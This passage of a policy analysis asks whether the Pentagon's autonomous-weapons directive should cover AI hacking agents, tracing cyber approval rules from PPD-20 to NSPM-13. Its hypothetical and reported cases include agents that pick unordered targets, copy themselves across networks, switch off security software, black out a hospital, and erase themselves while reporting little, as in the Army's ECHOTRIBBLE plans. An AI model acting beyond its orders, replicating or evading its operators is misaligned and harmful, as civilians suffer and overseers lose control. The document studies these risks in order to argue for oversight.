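By 2023, the White House had replaced the 2012 policy, and nobody needed to wait for a new process to settle. A presidential process could still have supported Horowitz's argument that other policies were enough. For AI hacking agents, whether those policies are enough depends on whether anyone examines the agent's behavior as well as the merits of the proposed operation.

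### A policy about physical weapons

People usually explain the directive with examples of physical weapons. Horowitz's 2025 article used a ship's gun, an air-to-air missile, a combat aircraft and a tank. The directive's 2012 definition of unintended engagement referred to "damage to persons or objects", which fits a stray missile better than a stolen password or a frozen computer.

Policymakers' attitudes toward cyber may have contributed to its exclusion. Scharre told C4ISRNET in 2018 that Pentagon policymakers seemed less concerned about losing control in cyberspace. "Because it isn't physical, I think they shrug it off", he said. He disagreed, pointing out that runaway malware could do far more harm than a runaway robot. His comment is evidence of what officials thought in 2018, but he was not describing the people who wrote the directive.

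The focus on physical weapons probably made the exclusion of cyber easier to accept, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The directive's text has covered non-kinetic force, such as jamming, from the start. If the drafters had thought the policy covered only physical force, they would have had little reason to exclude cyber by name. They also knew by 2012 that software could break machines, because Stuxnet had been public for two years.

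Little of this had changed by 2023, when the Pentagon kept both the non-kinetic wording and the cyber exclusion. The argument is weak for AI hacking agents anyway, as Work's example of the crashing airplane shows.

### Secrecy

In 2012, the government kept even its general policy on cyber operations secret. Much of what the public knows about Obama's policy comes from Edward Snowden's 2013 leak, as *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* recounts. But Directive 3000.09 was public from the start, so detailed rules for autonomous hacking tools might have revealed what the military could do, or at least confirmed what it was working on.

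Still, the drafters could have written a general rule despite the secrecy, requiring human judgment and realistic testing for autonomous cyber systems without describing any of them. The Plan X request openly discussed autonomous cyber operations in the same month that the Pentagon released the directive, and the exclusion itself mentions autonomous cyber systems. Scharre mentions secrecy as one reason that people understood cyberwarfare poorly, but he does not say that it prevented the drafters from publishing a rule. It may have contributed to the complexity that discouraged them.

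Secrecy was a weaker reason for leaving cyber out by 2023. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs had published doctrine on cyberspace operations, in which they acknowledged that permanent global superiority in cyberspace was impossible, as FAS's *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* reported. The Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (Ault and Hillebrand, 2023) included an appendix on cyberspace policies, strategies and guidance. The military still had good reason to hide particular tools and targets, and would have the same reason to hide the details of an AI hacking agent. But the Pentagon already publishes its rules for autonomous weapons while keeping the reviews of individual weapons secret, and it could do the same for AI hacking agents.

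## How military cyber operations are approved instead

The public rules for military hacking mostly govern operations. They specify who may approve an attack, which risks planners must estimate and whom the Pentagon must notify. Lawyers also review some hacking tools before the military uses them, but no public cyber policy clearly requires an official to examine how far a tool may act on its own. The main presidential policy is secret, so outsiders can check only part of Horowitz's claim that existing policies made it unnecessary for Directive 3000.09 to cover cyber tools.

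Suppose a hostile intelligence service rents a server in a friendly country and uses it to break into American power companies. US Cyber Command wants to get into the server and erase it.

### The process from 2012 to 2018

President Obama's rules for such a request were in *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, usually known as Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which he approved in October 2012. The Stanford researcher Herb Lin points out in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (2022) that the leaked text is still technically classified.

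Cyber Command's request would have gone up the chain of command to the defense secretary or the president. PPD-20 required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", meaning deaths, serious retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, or serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. The head of the department proposing the operation judged whether it met this test, so the defense secretary would have been the first to decide how risky the attack on the server was.

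The server's location was a separate problem because the United States normally needed the consent of any country where it expected an operation to have effects. Without consent, the president had to make an exception, unless the United States was acting in self-defense or the attack was part of a military action the president had already approved. Many operations would probably have needed the president's decision even if they were unlikely to hurt anyone. That may be why C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019) describes the old process as requiring presidential approval for all operations outside American networks, which is a broader requirement than the one in the text.

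The planners also had to coordinate with the State Department and the CIA's station chief in the friendly country. If another department objected, the dispute could go to a working group and then to committees of increasingly senior officials.

PPD-20 listed six things for these officials to consider: the operation's impact, its risks, its methods (how intrusive, timely, efficient and effective they were), the places and people it would affect, whether to notify anyone, and questions of legal authority and civil liberties. The list did not include autonomy. It was open-ended, so an official who feared that a tool would spread beyond the server could have raised that concern, but nobody had to ask whether an operator could switch the tool off.

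PPD-20 acknowledged that cyber operations can have effects far from their intended target, and called for more consultation because of this risk. Directive 3000.09 addresses a similar risk in physical weapons by requiring design limits and testing.

Two parts of PPD-20, issued by the White House in 2012, came closer to senior review. In an emergency, the defense secretary could order a defensive operation without waiting for the president, but had to keep it non-lethal and limit its size, scope and duration to what was necessary. PPD-20 also required the secretary to plan the testing and review of defensive countermeasures that do not break into anyone's computer. These were the mildest cyber tools, and the only ones for which it specifically required a testing plan.

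The process would also have been different if Cyber Command had only wanted to copy files from the server, because PPD-20 left ordinary intelligence collection under older procedures unless it was likely to have significant consequences.

### NSPM-13 and later revisions

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is classified and has not leaked, so the public knows it only through officials' descriptions. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that the memorandum let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. C4ISRNET's *It's a new era for cyber operations but questions remain* (2018) reported that the president could delegate them for particular missions.

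If the president had already delegated the mission of disrupting the hostile service's hacking, the secretary could approve the attack on the server without going back to the White House. Whoever held the delegated authority would also make the coordination decisions that the National Security Council used to make, according to a Joint Staff official whom Lin cites.

Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff said that civilian oversight still applied and that Cyber Command would receive only select, prescribed authorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (2018). A member of the Joint Staff said the same year that some decisions would always stay with the president. Other decisions depended on a discussion among top officials about what risks were appropriate in a particular mission area.

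The policy covered actions below the "use of force" threshold, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Engadget's *White House authorizes military cyber operations* (2018). Erasing a server would probably fall below that threshold, but destroying a power station's generator probably would not.

These descriptions all concern missions, risks and effects, and none mentions how much autonomy a hacking tool may have. The delegated authorities could still contain limits on tools, since the officials were summarizing a secret document for reporters. Representative Jim Langevin said that Congress had waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13. After reading it, he said he was more confident that "the necessary checks are in place", according to MeriTalk. But he was talking about whether American operations would make cyberspace less stable, so his statement is only weak evidence about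 the control of individual tools.

The later dispute over NSPM-13 was about diplomacy. Under the Trump policy, the Pentagon could override the State Department's objection to an operation without explaining why and without the White House knowing, according to a Washington Post report that Lin discusses. The Biden administration wanted the Pentagon to keep the State Department and the White House informed. In the example, the State Department might want that notice so it could warn the friendly country before Cyber Command erased a server there.

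Supporters of the Trump policy feared that more consultation would slow the military down. Congress had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose cyber policy, and its co-chairs' *Letter to Joseph R. Biden, President of the United States* argued that Congress had wanted quicker and more forward operations. In 2018, Congress had authorized "active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

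In November 2022, CyberScoop reported that a revised NSPM-13, which Biden had not yet signed, would preserve key parts of the Pentagon's authority over cyber operations. The Pentagon would have to send the White House details of planned operations well in advance, and other agencies could raise concerns through a "documented dispute resolution process". An agency could use that process to object to a badly controlled tool, but only if the plan included enough technical detail to reveal the problem.

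The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 as part of its new cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, a summary of a Nextgov/FCW report. A search found no public account of the outcome.

In August 2026 Trump signed a separate memorandum that lets vetted private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, compares the memorandum's approval process to NSPM-13's. Officials must review every operation and approve it in writing, and a company must notify the government if it comes to believe that an operation may kill someone or amount to an armed attack. The alert doesn't mention any limit on how much a company's software can decide for itself, although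 some of the procedures are in a classified annex. The memorandum doesn't govern Cyber Command, but it suggests that the White House still sees control mainly as a matter of approving operations.

### How long approval takes

A search found no public figures for how long approvals took before or after 2018. The evidence consists of complaints about the old process and a rough count of operations.

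Senator Mike Rounds said PPD-20 had "virtually paralyzed" Cyber Command's offensive operations outside armed conflict, C4ISRNET reported. John Bolton, the national security adviser who promoted NSPM-13, wrote that the approval process was "frozen solid" when he arrived. In April 2019 the federal government's chief information security officer credited the new policy with "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. The article described the new policy as much quicker than the old one. Rounds, Bolton and the security officer all supported the new policy or worked for the White House that had issued it. WorkScoop noted that defenders of the old process thought it helped officials consider all the possible repercussions of a cyberattack.

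According to C4ISRNET, an unnamed defense official said that in eight to ten years under the old approval process, he could count the military's cyber operations on "less than two fingers". He said the military had conducted many more since August 2018.

At first, this number seemed implausibly low to Lawfare, because Cyber Command had been hacking the Islamic State through a unit called Joint Task Force Ares. Lawfare suggested that the official had either counted the whole campaign as one approval or left out operations that supported an armed conflict. PPD-20 makes both readings plausible because it let commanders use cyber operations that were part of a military action the president had approved, so a single approval could cover many attacks. Rounds also limited his complaint to operations outside armed conflict.

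The count also doesn't measure speed, and NSPM-13 was not the only change in 2018. In the same month, Congress affirmed that the military could conduct cyber operations short of hostilities, and that year the Pentagon adopted a doctrine that favored operating outside its own networks. Both changes would have led commanders to propose more operations.

During a crisis in the summer of 2019, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian systems after Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone. Chesney mentions this case in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* and stresses the need to get access to an adversary's networks in advance. A quick attack may therefore depend on approvals officials gave months earlier.

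Approvals most likely became faster after 2018, since officials no longer had to send every sensitive request through the same interagency process. But public evidence does not show whether the typical wait fell by days or by months, so it is hard to judge how much an additional review of tools would slow the military in comparison.

### Planning, targeting and rules of engagement

Even with delegated authority, Cyber Command has to plan the attack on the server. Section 395 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, refers to some of what goes into such a plan: an estimate of collateral effects, an estimate of intelligence gained or lost, an assessment of the risk of political retaliation, and the probability of detection.

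In the example, the planners would have to consider whether an innocent company kept its files on the same server, and whether American spies were reading the hostile service's messages there and would lose access once the server was gone.

These estimates partly reflect the tool being used. If the erasing program could copy itself onto other machines, the estimate of collateral effects should be higher. But planners can estimate this well only if they know how the program behaves. Directive 3000.09 requires the builders of an autonomous weapon to learn how it behaves through realistic tests, while section 395 only presupposes that somebody has made an estimate.

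Lin argues that most cyber operations are too minor to need the president's approval, because the attacker can largely control how much damage a cyber weapon does. He would require it only in a few cases, such as operations that could affect an enemy's control of its nuclear weapons. This is sensible when the attacker knows what the tool will do. It works less well for an AI hacking agent that chooses its own route through a network, since officials might delegate approval of an operation they consider low-risk and then find that the agent did something they had not planned for.

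Planners also follow the military's targeting doctrine, which describes how the armed forces choose targets and match weapons to them. It covers cyberattacks as well as bombs. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026. The new version is unclassified but not public, and the only public version dates from 2018, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

According to the new doctrine, a human currently initiates actions, but its chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For example, an AI system might detect a new attack on a power company and start erasing the server while an operator watched. Directive 3000.09 would class a physical weapon that worked this way as autonomous, but the cyber exclusion exempts the hacking system.

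The chapter describes what the military may need, so it does not by itself authorize anyone to use such a system. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but Bloomberg found that it did not supply them. As Bloomberg describes it, the doctrine has no procedure for testing a tool's autonomy. The article does not discuss cyber operations.

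When Cyber Command's operators attack the server, they have to follow their rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how they may use force. The doctrine makes commanders responsible for obeying these rules. The detailed rules for cyber operations are secret. They could restrict autonomy in practice, for example by forbidding operators to affect any machine outside a named network. But operators can only obey that rule if the tool reliably stays within that network.

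### The legal review of cyber tools

The legal review is the best evidence for Horowitz's claim, because lawyers examine the tool itself. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, a guide for its lawyers and commanders, the department's policy of reviewing new weapons also covers those that use cyber capabilities. The lawyers ask whether the law specifically bans that type of weapon, whether the weapon's intended use would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate.

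Lawyers may consider autonomy when they ask whether a weapon is indiscriminate. The manual gives the example of an illegal weapon, a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems. If Cyber Command's engineers proposed to erase the server with a program like that, the lawyers should stop them.

The test for whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate is easy to pass, because a weapon fails only if nobody can use it in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians. Suppose an AI hacking agent attacks the right server nine times out of ten and enters a neighboring company's network the tenth time. The lawyers could reasonably conclude that the agent itself is legal because someone can aim it at a lawful target. Whether a particular attack with it would be lawful, and whether one failure in ten is acceptable, are separate questions.

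The Pentagon itself doesn't treat legality as enough for autonomous weapons, since senior review also covers testing, training and human judgment.

Some tools may not get a legal review at all. Under the manual, not every cyber capability is a weapon, and each service's regulations determine which ones need review. The Air Force's 2011 instruction, since replaced, required review of software meant to disrupt or destroy an enemy's systems or data, but not software meant solely to get into a system and collect data. Under that rule, the program that erases the server would have needed a review, while a program that broke in and copied its files would not. This distinction made sense for simple tools, but it is harder to apply to an AI hacking agent, because the same agent could be told to copy files one day and delete them the next.

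### What Congress learns

Three sections of title 10 provide for congressional oversight. The descriptions here follow the 2024 edition of the Code.

Section 394 makes the defense secretary responsible for preparing for military cyber operations and conducting them "when appropriately authorized", which leaves the approval process to the president. It also classes secret cyber operations as traditional military activities, which keeps them out of the separate legal process for covert action. The U.S. Code requires the secretary to brief the defense committees every quarter on recent operations.

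Section 395 requires written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. To count as sensitive, an operation must target a terrorist group or a country that the United States is not openly fighting. The planners must also have rated at least one of its risks as medium or high, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway. If they rated every risk of erasing the server as low, section 395 would not require notice unless the secretary decided to report the operation.

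Section 396 requires the secretary to send the committees a quarterly report combining the results of the legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons. The secretary must also report the use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours, so the committees might learn about the erased server even if the operation was not sensitive. Under the U.S. Code, neither requirement applies to covert action or to exercises held with the consent of the countries affected.

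These notices help Congress spot a pattern of failures, but they come too late to prevent the first one. Sections 395 and 396 also don't require the Pentagon to explain how autonomous a tool was. The committees could learn that the military had erased a server, but not whether a person or an AI agent had picked the method.

### Would senior review duplicate these rules?

The process for approving cyber operations can be stricter in one respect than senior review, at least when officials approve a single operation and not a whole mission. This strengthens the case for leaving cyber tools out of senior review. Officials judge a cyber operation against an actual target, with an estimate of the damage to everyone else. Senior review approves a weapon for a general kind of use, and commanders may then use it many times without returning to the reviewers.

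This approval process also works reasonably well for a hacking tool that follows a fixed script. The planners know in advance what the program will do on the server, so approving the plan more or less means approving the tool's behavior. A second review would repeat much of that work, particularly on legality and the risk to bystanders.

A plan can't fully describe what an AI hacking agent will do, because the agent chooses many of its steps after it starts. Officials can approve the goal of erasing the server, but not each step. They need to know how the agent behaves when something unexpected happens, and reviewing the plan for one operation is a poor way to find out. By then the engineers have finished the agent, and the people who want to use it may be in a hurry. The first stage of senior review comes early enough to make engineers add limits or a reliable way to stop the agent.

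On the public record, senior review would partly duplicate the existing rules on law and collateral damage, but it would add new checks on human control, testing and the ability to switch a tool off. Secret rules may already cover these. Cyber Command also has good reasons to test its tools carefully, since a clumsy intrusion can reveal a method that took years to develop, and the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules require testing of much of what it buys. But Horowitz's claim was about policy, and careful practice can slip when no rule requires it.

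The table compares each group of checks in senior review with the closest public rule for cyber operations.

| Check in senior review | Nearest public counterpart for cyber | What the counterpart leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over the use of force | Officials approve an operation or delegate a mission, and commanders must follow the rules of engagement | How much the tool decides after an operator starts it |
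| Limits on time and area | PPD-20 limited the scope and duration of emergency operations until 2018 | Any public requirement that a tool stop or ask for help at its limits |
| Risk to non-targets | Planners estimate collateral effects | Any duty to reduce the risk through the tool's design |
| Safety and security | The Pentagon must tell Congress about unauthorized disclosures of cyber weapons | Protection against failures and tampering before they happen |
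| Realistic testing | Ordinary purchasing rules, and PPD-20's plan for testing mild defensive measures | A specific test of whether an autonomous tool stays under control |
| Operators' training and ability to switch functions off | Section 394 requires the secretary to make forces ready for cyber operations | Whether operators understand the tool and can stop it |
| AI ethical principles | The same principles apply to the Pentagon's AI in general | Approval by senior officials who have checked that the tool follows them |
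| Legal review | Lawyers review cyber capabilities intended as weapons | Possibly tools that only break in and copy data |

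## What an AI hacking agent would face if the exclusion were deleted

If the Pentagon deleted the cyber exclusion, Directive 3000.09's rules on design, testing and legal review would apply to nearly every AI hacking agent that the military builds to do damage. Far fewer agents would need senior review, because most could fit one of the directive's exemptions.

Suppose the Pentagon has deleted paragraph 1.1.b(1), which contains the cyber exclusion, and left the rest of the 2023 directive unchanged. Cyber Command wants to shut down the command server of an enemy air-defense unit before an air strike. The server sends radar data to the unit's missile launchers. An operator gives an AI hacking agent the server's address and orders it to disable the server. The agent can't reach the server directly, so it may choose its own route through other machines, such as an office computer and a telephone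 company's router.

### Whether the agent is a weapon system

Paragraph 1.1.b(7) would still exclude any system that is not a weapon system. The directive relies on the *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient, but does not define "weapon".

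The definition of "weapon" rarely matters for bombs and missiles, but it does for software. *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009), a vocabulary that US Strategic Command proposed for military hacking, noted that the armed forces had never needed to define "weapon" because they had centuries of shared experience with physical ones. In cyber warfare, what counted as a weapon was less obvious.

The agent in the example would count as a weapon under any sensible definition, because its job is to stop an enemy's equipment from working. The Pentagon's lawyers already review some hacking tools as weapons.

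The weapon system would be the combination of the AI model, the software that lets it use hacking tools, the computers it runs on and its operators. The model alone might be the same one that office workers use to summarize their email, and the company that developed it would not need the Pentagon's approval to train it.

The agent's builders might try to avoid the earlier of the two approvals by claiming that the agent was not yet a weapon, but this argument should fail. They could cite Strategic Command's vocabulary, in which an offensive tool becomes a weapon through "weaponization", which includes adding control methods, safeguards, testing and trained operators. An agent that has not yet entered formal development would have few of these. However, the directive covers the design and development of weapon systems, so an agent could fall under it before weaponization, just as a missile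 could before it had a warhead.

The builders would have a better case if the agent only copied the unit's radar data and left the server running. Such an agent is probably not a weapon system, so paragraph 1.1.b(7) would keep it outside the directive even if the cyber exclusion were deleted. But its classification should depend on what it can do as well as on its orders, just as a fighter jet is still a weapon system when its pilot only takes photographs. If the agent can also delete files, the Pentagon should treat it as a weapon system even when an operator sends it to spy. An agent built only to spy might also crash the server by accident, with the same result as an attack, and the directive's testing rules would never have applied to it.

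### Whether the agent selects its own targets

If the command server is the agent's only target, the agent is semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the server. Paragraph 1.2.d(1) would then exempt the agent from senior review. It is less clear whether the office computer and the router, which the agent picked itself, also count as targets.

The directive does not define "engage", and the Pentagon's dictionary lists the word among terms whose ordinary meaning often applies. *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine publication that the military has since updated, is more helpful. It treats gaining access to "intermediary links and nodes" as maneuver, and cyberattacks as fires, the military's term for using weapons against a target. On this view, the agent maneuvers through the router but does not engage it.

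That is the best interpretation as long as the router keeps working normally. But the agent might switch off the router's security software for ten minutes to avoid detection. Strategic Command's vocabulary classifies a complete but temporary loss of a function as disruption, which is a form of attack. The agent would then have engaged a machine that no operator selected. If its builders intended it to do this to any machine it encountered, it would be an autonomous weapon.

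Someone could even argue that merely sending traffic through the router is an attack. Strategic Command's definition of "manipulate" includes controlling a target's functions to serve the commander's objectives, which might describe using a router as a relay. But the same document lists gaining access as a separate kind of effect. If sending traffic through a machine always counted as engaging it, nearly every agent that chose its own route would be autonomous, even if it affected only the server its operator had named.

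The agent might also find the command server too well protected and instead disable the network switch that connects the server to the launchers. The launchers would lose their radar data either way, but the agent would have selected a new target. Human planners can use this tactic under the updated doctrine. When they can't or don't want to reach a target directly, they can sometimes get a similar effect by "using a related target", according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023). To remain semi-autonomous, the agent would have to ask its operator before switching targets.

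Now suppose the operator orders the agent to disable any air-defense server of a certain model. The agent is then autonomous, for the same reason as a drone that hunts for a model of tank. But the directive treats some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. Similarly, even if the operator didn't know the server's address, the agent would arguably be semi-autonomous if the operator knew that the unit's closed network contained only one server of that model, but not if the agent could reach other networks.

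A hacking agent's operator may need only one sentence to go from a narrow order, such as "disable this server", to a broad one, such as "disable every server like it". Paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts a weapon only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, so the agent's builders could get the exemption by declaring that they intended only the narrow order. Commanders would need senior approval to use the broad order, but an operator could type it by accident, so it would be safer to build the agent to refuse it.

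### The exemption for non-lethal force

An agent that chooses which servers to attack would need senior review unless another exemption applied. The most likely one is paragraph 1.2.d(4), which covers autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets in accordance with DoDD 3000.03E". Crashing a server seems to meet every part of that description except "in accordance with DoDD 3000.03E".

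Directive 3000.03E, *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), was still listed in the Pentagon's *DoW Issuances* in August 2026. It sets policy on non-lethal weapons, which are designed to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimizing deaths and lasting damage. It specifically excludes "cyber operations", even if they have somewhat similar effects.

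If paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts only the weapons that Directive 3000.03E covers, no cyber tool can qualify, and an agent that chooses which servers to attack would need senior review. The wording gives this reading some support. The autonomy directive's discussion of legal reviews refers to Directive 3000.03E "where applicable", but paragraph 1.2.d(4) leaves out those words, which suggests that a weapon is exempt only if Directive 3000.03E covers it.

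But "in accordance with" could also mean that a weapon must follow any rules in Directive 3000.03E that apply to it. No rules there apply to cyber tools, so the agent could not break any and would be exempt. The flow chart in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive supports this interpretation. It exempts a weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and does not mention Directive 3000.03E.

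Jammers are another reason to prefer the lenient interpretation. Directive 3000.03E excludes jamming as well as cyber operations, so the strict interpretation would require senior review for autonomous jammers, even though electronic attack was the Department of Defense's own example of exempt force until 2023. The lenient interpretation is somewhat more likely, and Cyber Command would have good reason to argue for it. Anyone who wanted senior review of AI hacking agents would have to delete the cyber exclusion and rewrite paragraph 1.2.d(4).

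It is also unclear whether the word "materiel" covers data. Strategic Command's vocabulary describes materiel as an organization's equipment, apparatus and supplies. It says this could include an enemy's computer networks but calls it "quite a linguistic stretch" to include the information on them. An agent that crashed the command server would therefore attack materiel, but an agent that put false aircraft into the server's radar data might not, and might need senior review. That review would be sensible, since false radar data could lead the unit to shoot down an airliner, but it would result from an accident of wording.

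### Answering an incoming attack

Suppose the agent is guarding the network of an American air base when an intruder starts shutting down the base's radar. If the agent only blocks the intruder's traffic and repairs the base's own computers, it is probably not a weapon system. But if it breaks into the intruder's machine and disables it, it has selected and engaged a target. According to Federal News Network, joint doctrine allows the military to attack an attacker as part of a defensive mission, and states that this "may rise to the level of use of force". Calling the operation defensive would therefore not exempt the agent from the directive.

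The agent is a poor fit for the exemption for weapons that defend bases. An operator would have to be able to stop it in time, which would be hard if the whole exchange took a few seconds. The exemption also covers only "local defense to intercept" an attack. Disabling the intruder's machine, which may be on another continent, is closer to bombing a missile launcher than to shooting down the incoming missile. The defending weapon may be far from the base, but nothing in the text extends the exemption to distant targets.

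The agent might still be exempt under paragraph 1.2.d(4), because it would be using non-lethal force against a computer. This is worrying because intruders often work through hijacked machines, and an agent that mistook the owner for the intruder could shut down a clinic's computer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call attribution "crucial" for defensive action that goes beyond authorized self-defense and takes place outside the military's own networks.

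### Cutting power to a hospital

If an operator ordered the agent to cut the power to a hospital, the agent would be semi-autonomous. It would not need senior review, even if patients were likely to die, because paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons whether or not they are lethal. Legal advice and the rules of engagement would have to stop the order. Federal News Network notes that the military may direct cyberattacks only at military targets.

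It is easier to imagine the agent doing this without an order. While trying to disable the air-defense server, it works out that the simplest way is to switch off the substation that powers the server, which also supplies a hospital. Because the agent chooses the substation itself, it is acting as an autonomous weapon.

Paragraph 1.2.d(4) should not exempt an agent that may do this, but the wording is not clear enough to guarantee it. Strategic Command's vocabulary defines a weapon as non-lethal if nobody intends it to cause death or permanent injury, even if there is some chance that it will. Under that definition, the blackout could be non-lethal even if patients died. The reviewers would have good grounds to reject that reading. The flow chart exempts only weapons whose force is entirely non-lethal and non-kinetic, and the Joint Chiefs warn that tampering with computers that control physical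 processes can cause collateral physical effects.

But the exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon. If the builders intended the agent only to crash servers and never considered substations, it could get the exemption, skip the senior review that might have caught the mistake, and still cause the blackout.

The table shows which agents would need senior review under each interpretation of paragraph 1.2.d(4).

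| What the agent may do | If 1.2.d(4) can exempt cyber tools | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a server that an operator named, and only pass through other machines | No senior review | No senior review |
| Disable a named server, and disable other machines of its choice on the way | No senior review | Senior review |
| Disable any server of a certain model | No senior review | Senior review |
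| Copy data, with no ability to do damage | Probably outside the directive | Probably outside the directive |
| Disable the source of an incoming attack | No senior review | Probably senior review |
| Cut power to a hospital on an operator's order | No senior review, but almost certainly illegal | No senior review, but almost certainly illegal |
| Choose to cut power that also supplies a hospital | Senior review, if the builders admit that the agent may do this | Senior review |

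Deleting the cyber exclusion would still affect every agent in the table except the one that only copies data, because the directive's other rules would apply even without senior review.

### Targets, non-targets and areas in a network

If the Pentagon decided that the agent that may disable any server of a certain model needed senior review, the reviewers would first have to define its target. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 doctrine describes cyberspace in three layers: the physical network, the logical network and the "cyber-persona" layer, which includes the profiles of users and administrators. The command server could be a program in the logical layer that shares a physical machine with a civilian telephone service. If the target were the machine, the agent could shut down both and still have hit only its target. It would be better to define the target as the program, because everything else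 on the machine would then be a non-target, and the builders would have to account for the risk to the telephone service.

The machines that the agent passes through would also be non-targets, as would the people who depend on them and some enemy equipment. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement is broader than Strategic Command's definition of a collateral effect, which covers only harm to people and objects that would not be lawful military targets. Suppose a commander wanted one enemy headquarters to stay online so that it could order its troops to surrender. If the agent disabled that headquarters' server, that would be an unintended engagement even though no civilian would suffer.

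The agent would also have to finish its attacks within the "geographic area" that its commander intends. This limit can apply to a network because every machine has a physical location, and the Joint Chiefs' doctrine recognizes that cyberspace has "no stateless maneuver space". Limiting the agent to enemy territory would keep it off machines in neutral countries, but would not protect a hospital's server in the same building as a military one. The enemy could also move the command program to a computer in another country while the agent was looking for it, and an agent that followed the program there would be attacking its intended target outside the permitted area.

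The commander would need to list the networks the agent may enter, as well as the countries. The directive allows this because its check on time and area also covers "other applicable environmental and operational parameters". A time limit would have to apply to any copies of the agent left on other machines, since those could keep attacking after the operation was supposed to end.

### Applying the other checks

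On a closed military network, a commander might exercise enough human judgment by choosing the model of server, the permitted networks, the time limit and the actions that the agent could take on machines along the way. Those choices might not be enough on a network that the enemy shared with civilians.

Testers would have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", as the directive already requires for physical weapons. Strategic Command's vocabulary explains why this matters more for software. A Mk 84 bomb explodes with the same force in a desert or a city, but a cyber weapon's effect depends on the details of the network it attacks. If planners get those details wrong, the weapon may fail or the enemy may detect it. An AI hacking agent might cope better, because it can change its plan when it finds something unexpected. But the new plan might involve switching off a substation, so testers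 would need to try the agent on networks that its builders had not prepared it for.

Operators would also need clear feedback on what the agent was doing and a way to deactivate it. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the reviewers must consider, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Deactivating the agent would be difficult if it lost contact with its operator inside the enemy's closed network. Its builders would have to make it stop by itself when it reached the limits its commander had set, and show the reviewers that it did.

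## Whether AI hacking agents pose the dangers the review was built for

Several times in 2026, AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. If a physical weapon did this, it would count as an unintended engagement, which senior review is meant to make less likely. But the agents in the known cases were commercial models that companies and government researchers were testing. None is known to have been a military tool, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how a military tool would behave.

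### The case for review

A search found nobody who has argued publicly that Directive 3000.09 should cover AI hacking agents. Scharre came closest when he said in 2018 that autonomous weapons in cyberspace worried him more than physical ones, but he does not seem to have proposed changing the directive. The case for review therefore has to draw on the directive's purpose and other people's warnings about the agents.

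Suppose Cyber Command orders an AI hacking agent to shut down the computers of an enemy missile unit. The agent has to work out which computers those are, and it might pick a clinic's by mistake. It might find the right ones but reach them by a route it was ordered not to use, because that route is the easiest. If it can copy itself, a copy might reach a network unrelated to the operation. Each of these mistakes would cause harm that no commander intended, possibly before the operator noticed.

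Builders of physical autonomous weapons have to deal with similar failures through realistic testing, limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and a way to switch it off. If hacking agents can fail in the same ways, it is hard to see why the means of attack should decide whether anyone checks for those failures. This argument holds only if agents do fail in these ways and the military plans to give them enough freedom for the failures to matter.

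### What the US military is building

The most ambitious publicly known project is ECHOTRIBBLE, a program of Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of US Cyber Command. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarizes reporting by Sam Biddle of The Intercept on documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors. The Army wants agents that can find a target in an enemy network, copy themselves onto nearby tablets and computers, and disable the target temporarily or permanently, or delete it. The agents would then erase themselves. The nonprofit developing ECHOTRIBBLE with the Army specifies that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight".

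In one scenario from a June presentation to vendors, someone loads the agent onto a laptop. The agent finds other possible targets on the same network and makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Under the directive's definitions this agent would probably be autonomous, because it would look for targets that no operator had chosen. Operators could give it triggers that set what and where to attack, and a narrow enough one, such as a list of particular machines, might make it semi-autonomous. But the scenario suggests the Army wants the agent to have more freedom than that.

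The agents would also report back as little as possible to avoid detection, leaving the operator with little idea of what they were doing. If an agent hit the wrong computer and then erased itself, investigators might never learn why. Such limited communication would make it hard to meet the directive's requirements for clear feedback and a way to deactivate the agent.

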